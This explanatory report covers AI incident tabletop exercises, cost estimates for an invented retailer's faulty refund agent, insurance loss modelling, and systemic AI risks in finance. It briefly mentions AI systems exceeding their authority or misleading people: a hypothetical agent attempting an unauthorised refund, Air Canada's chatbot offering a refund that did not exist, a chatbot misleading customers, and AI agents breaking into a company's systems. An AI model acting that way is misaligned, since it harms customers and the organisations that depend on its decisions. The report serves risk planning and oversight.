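Few organisations can assemble 15 senior people for an afternoon. The National AI Centre designed its exercises for three to five people, including a facilitator. The facilitator does not need to be senior or have technical knowledge. An exercise takes 60 minutes: 10 for the introduction and briefing, 10 for a first discussion, 30 for injects and 10 to agree on actions. Participants read the centre's general guidance on AI beforehand but do not see the scenario until the day of the exercise.

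The three scenarios are a chatbot that starts giving customers misleading information, a recruitment tool that raises concerns about discrimination, and a grant application written with AI that turns out to contain inaccurate citations and claims. The facilitator steers the discussion away from how the AI works and towards who is accountable for it. The group should finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months.

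That last limit is a good idea, since teams tend not to follow through on a list of 30 actions. Under the guide, facilitators should not change the core of the scenario, and the exercise does not aim for a single correct outcome. This is a weakness because a team could discuss accountability thoughtfully for an hour without ever having to choose between two bad options. The invented retailer might start with the chatbot exercise to learn the format and then write one about its own agent.

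In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also runs 60-minute role-plays. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. In the In-Q-Tel slides *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Brennen therefore recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every system before deployment, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks.

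RAND Europe and CISA both built their government exercises around cyber attacks, while none of the three Australian scenarios has an attacker. The Australian scenarios are probably closer to what most organisations will face. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents in which 95% involved no attacker. However, those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and attacks may now make up a larger share.

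### What boards should settle in advance

A board of directors usually can't meet quickly enough to decide whether to stop a failing system, so its main contribution comes before an incident. In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, Brown (2026) expects that after an AI system causes harm, people will ask the board why it allowed the system to act that way, rather than whether it responded quickly. Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who sits on several boards, thinks many directors assume that AI incidents look like cyber security incidents and so rehearse the wrong scenario.

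Brown recommends that boards document clear escalation thresholds so that nobody overlooks an ambiguous failure. Brown also recommends that they give one committee the authority and expertise to oversee incidents. An exercise for directors should test those thresholds and the committee's decisions, and check whether the necessary records exist.

Drawing partly on five RAND exercises, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests basic measures for smaller organisations that use AI but don't develop it. These organisations should make one executive responsible for AI, know where they use it, sort those uses by risk, and have procedures for a person to override the important ones.

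Brennen's list of topics for an incident policy distinguishes who makes decisions during an incident from who is accountable for the response. The board of the fictional retailer could make the refunds executive responsible for stopping the agent, ask to be told about any failure that causes more than 10,000 wrong approvals, and require a second person to agree before anyone restarts the agent.

Xiyue proposes a firmer separation for incidents at AI developers, in which experts diagnose the problem and accountable officials decide which trade-offs society should accept. This keeps technical staff from making political choices, but it can be slow. In Xiyue's outline, officials make the main decisions between 24 and 48 hours after the incident begins. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would speed this up, because officials would already have decided how to respond to a given finding.

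### Whether to stop the refund agent

The compound scenario assumes that the invented retailer turns off the main agent on the fourteenth day, as soon as it discovers the corruption. Because the shutdown is one of the retailer's own actions, the retailer needs to test it in the exercise.

In the exercise, the players leave the agent on. The escalation plan allows the operations manager to switch to the standby agent, but it doesn't authorise anyone to run refunds without an agent. Before taking such a drastic step, the refunds executive asks finance how many refunds are going wrong. The facilitator moves the clock forward day by day, and the figure arrives after five days.

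The calculation they needed is short. The retailer's staff can decide 2,000 requests a day by hand, so turning the agent off leaves 8,000 unhandled. The retailer estimates that each of these costs it $15 in extra calls, compensation and lost custom. Stopping therefore costs

8,000 × $15 = $120,000 a day.

If the agent stays on, it wrongly approves 3,000 requests a day, which is 2,950 more than the baseline of 50. At $80 each, continuing costs

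2,950 × $80 = $236,000 a day.

If *e* is the share of requests wrongly approved in excess of the baseline, continuing costs 10,000 × $80 × *e*, or $800,000 × *e*, a day. Stopping costs $120,000 a day, so it is cheaper once excess errors pass 15% of requests. In the exercise, each day of waiting costs $116,000 more than stopping would have, or $580,000 over the five days.

The executive only needed to know whether the error rate was above or below about 15%. Staff could have found this out by checking 100 randomly chosen decisions against the returned goods. If 30% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding 15 or fewer errors is less than one in 1,000. If only 5% are wrong, staff would almost never find more than 15. Suppose the check takes a day.

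The other remedy is a decision right, which is authority to make a particular decision, granted in advance. The executive could have had permission to turn the agent off as soon as a reconciliation failed, without waiting for a figure. The table compares the cost of the five days under each arrangement, for the actual fault and for a milder one that the executive couldn't have ruled out:

| Arrangement | If 30% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
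|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent on and wait five days for a figure | $1,180,000 | $180,000 |
| Leave it on, check 100 decisions in a day, then decide | $716,000 | $180,000 |
| Stop at once and wait five days for a figure | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Stop at once, check 100 decisions in a day, then decide | $600,000 | $264,000 |

At the 30% rate, the check alone saves $464,000, which is most of what the retailer could have saved. The decision right alone saves slightly more at that rate but does very badly if the fault is mild, because the agent stays off for four days after a check would have cleared it.

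If the retailer does the check, stopping first saves $116,000 when the fault is serious and wastes $84,000 when it is mild. Stopping first is therefore better if the executive thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 42%. That is close enough that either choice is reasonable, as long as the retailer makes it beforehand.

The check is much less useful if people have to meet before acting on its result. The retailer should combine the two remedies in one rule: when a reconciliation fails, staff check 100 decisions that day, and if more than 15 are wrong, the executive or a named deputy turns the agent off without asking anyone else. The daily check of ten decisions against the returned goods would be better still, because the retailer wouldn't have to wait for the reconciliation.

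A player might also suggest a third option: leave the agent on but hold every payment for 48 hours, much as Railway now delays deletions. That would give staff time to catch some of the wrong refunds, and honest customers would wait only two days. Someone would then have to check, outside the exercise, whether the payment system can hold payments.

The $15 cost of an unhandled request is the least certain number here. If it were $30, stopping the agent would cost $240,000 a day, and leaving it on would be slightly cheaper even at the 30% error rate. The cost would also rise the longer the agent was off. If staff took the oldest requests first, the first customers would pass the retailer's seven-day limit on the ninth day, almost a week before the standby agent would be ready. The board should agree on the $15 before an incident, since it is largely a judgement about how much it matters that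 honest customers have to wait.

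## Estimating the financial loss in a scenario

The invented retailer could decide whether to stop the refund agent by comparing just two daily costs, but it needs to know the cost of the whole scenario to decide how much cash to hold, how much insurance to buy or how much to spend on better checks.

### Which losses an organisation can calculate

Most scenarios involve several kinds of loss, and some are much easier to estimate than others. For the invented retailer:

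| Kind of loss | Example | How well the retailer can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments | Refunds it didn't owe | Well, from the number of requests and the average refund |
| Interruption | Requests that nobody handles while the agent is off | Fairly well, from normal daily volumes |
| Repair | Staff and supplier time spent correcting the records | Roughly, from earlier repairs |
| Compensation | Payments to customers who waited | Roughly if it sets the amount itself, poorly if a court does |
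| Fines | A penalty from a regulator | It can look up the legal maximum but has to guess the likely amount |
| Lost customers | Sales it would have made next year | Mostly a guess |

Guesses can easily account for most of the uncertainty in a loss estimate. In *Structured Scenarios*, Yao, Condamin and Naim (2018) worked through a cyber attack that shuts down a bank's critical applications. They called the amount of business that depends on each application "objective", because a bank can look it up, and used $4 billion to $6 billion for securities trades. They called the compensation rate "subjective" and, for a long outage, put it between zero and $300 per million dollars of trades. Compensation could therefore range from nothing to $1.8 million, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the rate.

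It's also easy to count the same loss twice. The invented retailer's estimate of $15 per unhandled request already includes extra calls, compensation and lost business, so the retailer shouldn't add those as separate items.

### What the refund scenarios cost

Counting only the wrong approvals above the baseline of 50 a day, the invented retailer would lose:

| Scenario | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
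| Adverse | 450 × $80 = $36,000 a day, for 3 days | $108,000 |
| Severe | 2,950 × $80 = $236,000 a day, for 14 days | $3,304,000 |
| Compound | The severe loss, plus 5 days of hesitation at $236,000 and 10 days of manual handling at $120,000 | $5,684,000 |

By itself, the standby agent's 15-day outage would cost nothing, because the main agent would be doing the work. In the compound case, the outage adds $2.38 million. If the retailer estimated the two failures separately and added the results, it would get $3.304 million, 42% too low.

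These totals leave out repairs and fines, and assume the retailer recovers none of the money. If it recovered a fifth of the excess refunds, the compound loss would fall by about $900,000. If each unhandled request cost $30 rather than $15, the loss would rise by $1.2 million, about as much as five more days of undetected corruption would add.

I worry most about the assumption that the retailer receives 10,000 requests a day throughout. If word spread that it was refunding items nobody had sent back, more people would ask for refunds, and the daily loss would grow.

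### Exposure, occurrence and impact

A single total for each scenario doesn't show how the loss varies with the assumptions. Operational risk specialists at banks have a more systematic method, which Yao and colleagues call XOI, for exposure, occurrence and impact:

- **Exposure** is the number of things the event could strike, such as systems, employees or suppliers.
- **Occurrence** is the chance that the event strikes any one of them in a given period.
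- **Impact** is the cost if it does, which depends on drivers such as the time to recovery.

Experts give a value or a range for each driver, and a computer then simulates a year many times. In each simulated year, it draws the number of exposed units, whether the event strikes each one and the cost of each strike, then adds up the costs. Yao and colleagues suggest a million repetitions. Sorting the yearly totals shows, for example, the loss the organisation would exceed in one year out of a thousand.

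The hardest part is often choosing the unit of exposure. Patrick Naim, who helped develop the method and runs the consultancy Elseware, said in the sponsored interview *Industrialising the challenge process* that units must be exposed independently, so assessing cyber risk one workstation at a time makes no sense.

For the invented retailer, the right unit is the record feed, because one fault there affects every refund request that relies on it. If the simulation instead treated each of 10,000 requests a day as having an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the daily number of errors would nearly always be between 30 and 70, and the severe case would almost never occur.

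Multiplying the experts' answers together is also a useful check on them. In the bank example, there are five applications, each with a 5% to 20% chance of a serious attack in a year. At the midpoint of 12.5%, and if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.875⁵ = 49%.

An expert may think 12.5% sounds reasonable but not believe that the bank will suffer a serious attack nearly every other year. In that case, one of the numbers needs to change.

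Analysts can also use the simulation to test an improvement by changing one driver. For example, the daily check of ten decisions against the returned goods would cut the time to the alarm in the severe case from 14 days to an average of about 1.2, and the loss before the alarm from $3.304 million to roughly $280,000.

The best evidence on the method comes from a pilot in 2017 and 2018. Condamin's *A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios* reports that eight US banks used the same structure to assess six scenarios. For some scenarios, one bank's estimate of the one-in-1,000 loss was ten times another's, even after adjusting for revenue. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to real differences between the banks' businesses and the rest to how highly the experts rated their own controls.

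The method shows which driver experts disagree about, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The estimate is also hard to check against reality because such losses are so rare. Naim warns against false precision and recommends aiming for reasonable orders of magnitude. By that standard, the invented retailer should probably tell its board "three to six million dollars" rather than $5,684,000.

### A random number of random losses

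The compound Poisson model is a standard way for insurers to describe losses over a period. A random number of events, *N*, each cause a random loss, *X*, and the total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

*N* follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average number in the period is λ, the chance of exactly *n* events is

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!

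The hypothetical retailer estimated a 5% chance of a corrupted feed each year, so the expected number of corruptions over ten years (λ) is about 0.5. The chance of no corruption in that time is 61%, of one 30%, of two 8%, and of three or more about 1%.

If the corruption could begin at any point between two fortnightly reconciliations, each event would last from zero to 14 days, with every length equally likely, and would cost up to $3.304 million. Total losses over ten years would then have about a 5% chance of exceeding $3.304 million, which would take at least two events. The most likely ten-year total is zero, which an average such as the expected annual loss would not show.

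Analysts have to choose a distribution for *X*. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies the model to what AI providers pay to run their customers' prompts. It considers the gamma distribution, which keeps the algebra simple, and the lognormal, which allows for a few prompts that cost far more than the rest. These costs are unusually easy to model because they break down into things a provider can count, such as input and output text and the use of other software. Wrong refunds are similar, since the retailer can count them and knows the average price.

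The assumptions about *N* are harder to defend. After one corruption the retailer would presumably check its records more often, so the rate wouldn't stay constant. For an insurer, the bigger problem is the assumption that losses are independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that if many policyholders use the same model and it fails, they all suffer losses at once.

### How fast a loss can grow

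The refund scenarios assume that the retailer loses the same amount every day until someone stops the agent. A trading failure in 2012 shows how much the total loss depends on the time it takes to stop the software, and that the rate of loss can increase while people are trying to fix the problem. The software was ordinary automation, not modern AI, but it acted quickly and without human approval, as many AI agents do.

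The firm was Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later software change had left the function unable to detect when it had finished filling an order.

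When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left it with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million.

That is over $10 million for each minute the system ran. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. (It probably didn't build up evenly, because share prices were moving and the fault spread.)

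Knight had several chances to stop sooner. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that would halt trading.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

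An estimate made beforehand from the 212 customer orders would have been tiny. The useful inputs were how much the system could trade per minute and how many minutes it would take to stop it. The loss per minute may also change, so a scenario writer can include a version in which the first repair increases it.

### Measuring what an agent could do

An insurer or regulator can gather much of this information before anything goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed a list of exposure measures to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In its July 2026 response to the board's consultation, AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it suggested that financial institutions could track:

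- how many financial actions an agent can initiate, and of what types
- the maximum value and speed of the transactions it has authority to make
- how many records it can access and how sensitive they are
- whom it can contact outside the organisation
- which critical systems, tools and providers it depends on
- how many institutions or business lines share its model, platform or data source
- how long it takes to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile a mistake

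AIUC issues certificates under its own standard for AI agents and disclosed a commercial interest in firms adopting third-party assurance. The list still seems sensible, and an organisation can gather most of these figures without buying anything.

Two of the measures are enough to calculate an upper limit on the invented retailer's loss. Its agent handles $800,000 of requests a day, and corrupted records could go unnoticed for 14 days. If the number of requests stays normal, the agent could pay out at most $11.2 million in that time, including refunds that the retailer owes. This limit is far above the severe estimate, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of the error rate.

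AIUC also sketched a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and the controls it listed include limits on the rate or size of transactions. The invented retailer already limits the size of refunds, but this doesn't catch the wrong ones. A limit on the total paid per hour might help, provided that reaching it triggers an automatic stop, which Knight's $2 million limit didn't do.

### Borrowing losses from similar processes

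New AI systems have no loss history, so analysts may want to use figures from something similar. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal way to do this. The analyst breaks a workflow into stages and gives each stage a probability distribution for its cost or delay. Where AI takes over a stage, the analyst substitutes a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process. For an AI system that picks warehouse items, this could be based on data from older picking robots.

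The analyst can adjust the borrowed distribution by adding a small chance of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

Here F(t) is the borrowed probability that picking takes no longer than *t*, F_Z(t) is the same probability when an extreme failure occurs, and ε is the probability of such a failure. Perrier suggests an ε of 2% for the warehouse, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Another approach is to start with the old process's distribution, refit it as the AI system produces data, and test whether its shape still fits.

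The stages also affect one another, and Perrier offers two ways to model this. One is a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states such as working, minor failure and major failure, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. AI might make minor failures rarer but add a small chance of going straight from working to major failure. For the invented retailer's compound case, the chain could give the standby agent a 20% chance of failing if the feed is corrupted and a 4.2% chance otherwise.

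A copula combines the stages' separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. The analyst can then specify how strongly a bad result at one stage goes with a bad result at another. Perrier uses a Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of correlation from the normal distribution. This is questionable for compound scenarios because it treats the most extreme outcomes at different stages as almost independent. Perrier mentions alternatives, some of which don't have this problem.

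Perrier tried both methods on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking items and delivering them. The table shows the average result in the worst 5% of simulations, and higher values are worse. The two rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Method | No AI | AI for picking only | AI at all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | 50 | 45 | 63 |
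| Markov chain | 130 | 166 | 211 |

Using AI for picking makes the worst cases milder in the copula version but more severe in the Markov chain version. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss, but the average rises in the Markov version.

The copula example also has basic problems. It adds forecast errors, in percentage points, to picking and delivery times, so a forecast that is 15% too low cancels out 15 units of delay. The AI forecaster's supposedly extreme errors average 3.74, which is less than the standard deviation of its ordinary errors, 10. These results therefore aren't evidence of how AI affects a business, though breaking the work into stages is still a good idea.

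### When borrowing is justified

The closest comparison for the hypothetical refund agent is the staff who decided refunds before it. Their records would show how large a typical wrong refund is and how often customers pay the money back. There's little reason to think these figures would change much with an AI agent, so it's reasonable to use them in the estimate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) similarly think that insurers can extrapolate the severity of AI losses from incidents that didn't involve AI (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

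The retailer could learn very little from its staff's records about how many refunds an agent could get wrong at once, or for how long. Employees mostly make separate mistakes, so one person's mistakes hardly change the total, whereas an agent can repeat the same mistake on every similar request until someone stops it.

Even a firm's own history can be a badly misleading guide to how much it could lose. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices. Less than a year later, another automation error cost the firm about 60 times as much.

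Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, arguing that past records can support an insurance price only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable records of its actions. The refund agent would probably meet this condition, but a general-purpose assistant with access to a company's whole network would not.

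They also tested whether prices carry over to an unfamiliar type of customer. Using records from real coding agents, they set prices based on three of four customer types and tested them on the fourth. Compared with charging everyone the same price, their method reduced the average error by 69% for financial customers and by at least 93% for the other types.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers set the losses using their own rules, with 31 public cases as a guide to the scale in dollars. No history of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels they reviewed, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. The test shows that the rules are consistent across customers, but it doesn't show that real losses would follow them.

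Borrowed figures also go out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, so loss data can come from systems quite unlike those now in use. The retailer should at least recheck its borrowed figures whenever it gives the agent a new permission.

### What insurers have published

Insurers have begun to publish AI loss scenarios, though mostly without dollar amounts. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, listed scenarios ranging from an AI-controlled water system contaminating drinking water to an airport system failure that delays flights.

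There were 65 scenarios in total, across ten classes of insurance. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members about them and received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. Only four scenarios attracted enough answers to analyse. The association scored each out of five for viability (roughly, whether it could happen now) and for magnitude, then multiplied the two:

| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall |
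|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction causes system downtime | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Products that AI designed or made need a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association makes clear that these are opinions. It had no claims data, and many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they knew little about how their customers used AI. No scenario had more than 19 responses.

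Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For system downtime, over a third expected a loss of about 15% of a typical policy's limit, while a quarter thought it could reach the full limit. Multiplying the scores gives a likely but minor loss the same rating as an unlikely but enormous one, although an insurer would need far more capital for the second.

Trout and colleagues recommend that risk modellers go beyond narratives by defining the event in each AI catastrophe scenario precisely and estimating the probable maximum loss, as well as the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Their project was led by AIUC, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Insurers already make such estimates for cyber attacks. One scenario from Lloyd's has three levels of severity, with probabilities from 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000 a year. Comparable figures for AI would still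 rely heavily on judgement, but others could at least challenge the assumptions.

CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, has sorted AI losses into six families. The family closest to the refund agent is "automated decision failure", in which an AI system makes a bad decision with real consequences (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, *AI Catastrophe Risk*). One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a customer a refund that didn't exist. The airline had to honour the offer.

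Laux and colleagues warn that a company may have no insurance for the harm its AI does to the company itself, even if it is covered for harm to customers. Most of the invented retailer's loss is money that its own agent gave away. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers such losses before subtracting any insurance payment from the $5.684 million.

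## Failures that spread across many organisations

The loss estimates for the invented retailer assume that every other company is operating normally. The retailer's suppliers answer the phone, and the standby agent, when it is working, can handle all of the retailer's requests. If the same failure hit many companies at once, both assumptions might be wrong.

Suppose the first supplier's agents decide refunds for ten retailers of the same size, and all ten have the second supplier as their fallback. The second supplier keeps enough capacity for 30,000 requests a day because it expects no more than three clients to need it at once. When the invented retailer tests its fallback alone, the standby agent handles all 10,000 of its daily requests. But if the first supplier has an outage, the ten retailers need 100,000 decisions a day. If the second supplier divides its capacity equally, the retailer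 gets 3,000, and its staff can decide 2,000 more by hand. The remaining 5,000 requests go unhandled, which at $15 each costs $75,000 a day. After two weeks, customers start to wait longer than the retailer's seven-day limit.

The retailer's own test was sensible, but it missed the shortage because the shortage depends on nine other companies' contracts. A company usually knows its direct suppliers, but not who else relies on them or who supplies them. It can't easily tell whether its competitors' AI models would react to an event the same way as its own. It also tends to assume that help will be available, because in past incidents it was usually the only company asking for it.

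Much of the work on this problem comes from financial authorities, because they can see many firms at once. They worry mainly about AI suppliers, trading agents and cyber attacks.

### When an AI supplier fails

A compromise at an AI supplier can be much harder to spot than an outage. Clients notice an outage within minutes because the service stops, but if an attacker tampers with the model or an update to it, the service keeps giving answers. A bank that uses the service to screen payments might let more fraud through for weeks before the losses were large enough to measure. If its competitors used the same supplier, their fraud losses would rise too, so comparing the bank's losses with the industry average wouldn't reveal the problem.

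The failure can then reach organisations that have never dealt with the supplier. For example, a bank in trouble may pay other banks late or not at all, causing them to lose money.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulated this chain in September. The simulation contains 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, with 2,476 supplier-bank links and 1,400 financial exposures between banks. A bank uses about 11 suppliers on average. The median supplier serves 32 banks, but the largest serves 194.

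An attacker first compromises one supplier. The simulation then runs for 25 to 30 days, and each day it repeats these steps:

1. Each compromised supplier has a 10% chance of infecting any other supplier with which it shares a client bank. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.
2. Each compromised supplier may damage the banks it serves. The chance of damage is 6 × (*s* ÷ *A*) × (0.5 + *d*), where *s* is the bank's exposure to the supplier, *A* is the bank's assets and *d* is its dependence on AI, from 0 to 1. Damage raises the bank's impairment, which also runs from 0 to 1, by between 0.10 and 0.35.
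3. A bank whose impairment has reached 0.4 passes losses to the banks exposed to it. The loss is 55% of the exposure, multiplied by the level of impairment.
4. A bank defaults if the losses it receives exceed 94% of its capital. It then passes on the full 55%.

Leytes ran six scenarios 20 times each. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the 95th percentile, which is the level that only about one run in 20 exceeds:

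| Scenario | Impaired banks | Loss in $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| One minor supplier | 12 (28) | 0 (0) |
| One mid-ranking supplier | 71 (99) | 194 (612) |
| One top supplier | 128 (156) | 1,612 (3,104) |
| One top supplier, denser links between banks | 141 (177) | 2,113 (4,418) |
| One top supplier, repairs take twice as long | 152 (188) | 2,342 (4,774) |
| Two top suppliers at once | 187 (211) | 3,021 (5,890) |

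In this simulation, losses depend far more on which supplier fails than on how many fail. The mean loss from the failure of one top supplier is roughly a quarter of all the capital that the simulated banks hold. That is more than eight times the loss from a mid-ranking supplier, although the top suppliers score only about three times as high on the simulation's measure of how critical a supplier is. In a separate run, Leytes compromised ten minor suppliers at once, which impaired about 27 banks but caused almost no loss.

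None of these figures describes a real banking system. Leytes generated the suppliers, the banks and the links between them from statistical distributions chosen to look realistic, didn't calibrate them to any country, and warns against reading any result as a forecast. With only 20 runs, the 95th percentile is also little more than the second-worst run. (The paper's text is careless with one of these figures. It gives the rise in the 95th-percentile loss with denser links as 31%, which is actually the rise in the mean. The table implies 42%.)

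I think the first step is a bigger problem than the synthetic data. A supplier shares client banks with about 41 others on average, so at the start of an outbreak each compromised supplier would infect about

0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 23 others

before it recovered. In the top-supplier scenario, an average of 43 of the 60 suppliers are compromised at the peak. The scenario is therefore much closer to the collapse of most of the AI industry than to the failure of one company. Having a client in common doesn't normally let an attacker move from one supplier to another, and Leytes acknowledges that this would really depend on shared code and login systems. The rule also makes the mildest result hard to explain. Even a supplier with a single client bank would share it with about ten others, so an infection that began there should usually spread widely too, yet it reaches only six suppliers on average.

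The simulation is still useful for deciding what to put in a scenario. Repair time has a large effect, and a client can ask its supplier about it. In the detailed example, the number of compromised suppliers peaks on day 5 and the number of impaired banks on day 12, so a scenario that ends when the supplier announces a fix would probably miss the worst week. Leytes treats an outage, a tampered model and stolen data as the same event once they reach the banks. A scenario writer should separate them, because an outage would be detected in minutes, while a tampered model might take weeks to detect.

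### Trading agents that react alike

Herding happens when many traders respond to the same event in the same way and make a price movement larger. AI agents could herd without communicating, simply because their developers trained them on similar data or built them on the same model.

A firm can't find this kind of failure by testing its own agent, as an invented example shows. Ten funds each let an AI agent trade the same share, and each fund's sale would lower the share price by 1% of its starting value. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

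- **The agents differ.** The first sells after a 3% fall, the second after 6%, the third after 9% and so on. The first agent's sale takes the total fall to 4%, which isn't enough to trigger the second, and the selling stops.
- **The agents are alike.** All ten sell after a 3% fall, and the total fall is 13%.

A fund that tested its agent alone would predict a 4% fall in both cases. Real markets have other buyers and can halt trading, so the difference might be smaller, but the fund's test would still leave out the other nine sales.

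This channel is more speculative than the other two. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work. Few seemed to let it trade by itself. The Bank expects that firms may rely on it more directly if it starts to outperform older models in tests.

In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working with authorities abroad on simulations of herding. Breeden (2026) explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the aim is to learn when AI agents would behave alike and whether different objectives would make them less likely to worsen a crisis. In one of these simulations, Project Logos, agents based on large language models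 manage portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank is running it with the London centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks.

Simulation suits this problem because researchers can give every agent the same model, then vary the models and compare the results. However, a simulated market can only include the kinds of behaviour its designers thought of, and its agents may not resemble the ones firms eventually use.

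Customers could herd as well. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of experts from industry and elsewhere, discussed whether AI tools could influence customers' behaviour at scale. For instance, if thousands of savers asked the same assistant whether their bank was safe, they might all get the same answer within an hour. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one member suggested that AI agents might drive such behaviour, which would call for stronger controls, including kill switches. A kill switch needs its own scenario, because turning off every trading agent in a falling market would stop the agents that were selling but also any that were about to buy.

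### AI-enabled attacks on many firms at once

Banks run much of the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them. It used to take a long time for a newly found flaw to lead to attacks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, explains in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that people who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before making the flaw public. Attackers then need more time to build a working attack, and firms can install the patch in the meantime.

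AI shortens this process and also finds more flaws, so firms have more patches to install. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number, according to the Bank's July report. AI can also help attackers work out from a patch which flaw it repairs, then attack firms that haven't installed it. The ESRB thinks the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. Attackers might then learn how to exploit a flaw before some firms can test the patch.

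Firms would have to choose between installing patches quickly, which could break something, and testing them while the flaw stays open. If many firms rushed to install the same faulty patch, their systems would all fail at once without any attack. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the largest US companies over $5 billion.

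In July, the Bank set out three ways this could develop:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** The number of unfixed flaws is roughly stable. Constant patching still strains firms and causes some outages, and firms may come to depend on a few AI developers for their defence.
- **Shared suppliers fall behind.** Large banks adapt, but smaller suppliers and sectors such as telecoms don't. An attack on one of them disrupts several banks at once, and so could a supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution.
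- **Attackers get ahead.** AI improves rapidly, criminals get it quickly and firms adapt too slowly. Attackers exploit the same flaws at many firms, and suppliers may be unable to help all their clients at the same time.

These scenarios are exploratory and have no specific trigger, failed control or timeline, so a bank would have to turn them into event scenarios before testing anything. The second, a precautionary shutdown, is probably the best place to start. It is an interesting case because clients lose the service even though the supplier is acting responsibly.

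The ESRB also wrote three scenarios, ordered by severity, and did not assign likelihoods to them. In the mildest, criminal groups use frontier AI to attack small banks and other small financial firms, as well as companies that hold cryptocurrency. Most of the banks suffer minor losses and only one fails, but several crypto firms lose so much data or money that some go bankrupt. The financial system as a whole keeps working despite these failures.

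When the Bank and the ESRB wrote these scenarios, the evidence for them came mostly from laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the latest models could complete its simulated attacks on small company networks, but nobody was defending those networks. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can get into a real company's systems. The damage was limited, but the break-in is especially relevant here because so many AI developers use that company's platform.

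The Bank expects firms to keep planning for "severe but plausible" disruption, but warns that AI may raise that standard by making faster, larger and more correlated attacks plausible. A firm should probably revise its scenarios if it wrote them a few years ago and assumed that only one supplier would fail and that plenty of outside help would be available.

### What the Bank of England has tested so far

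The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

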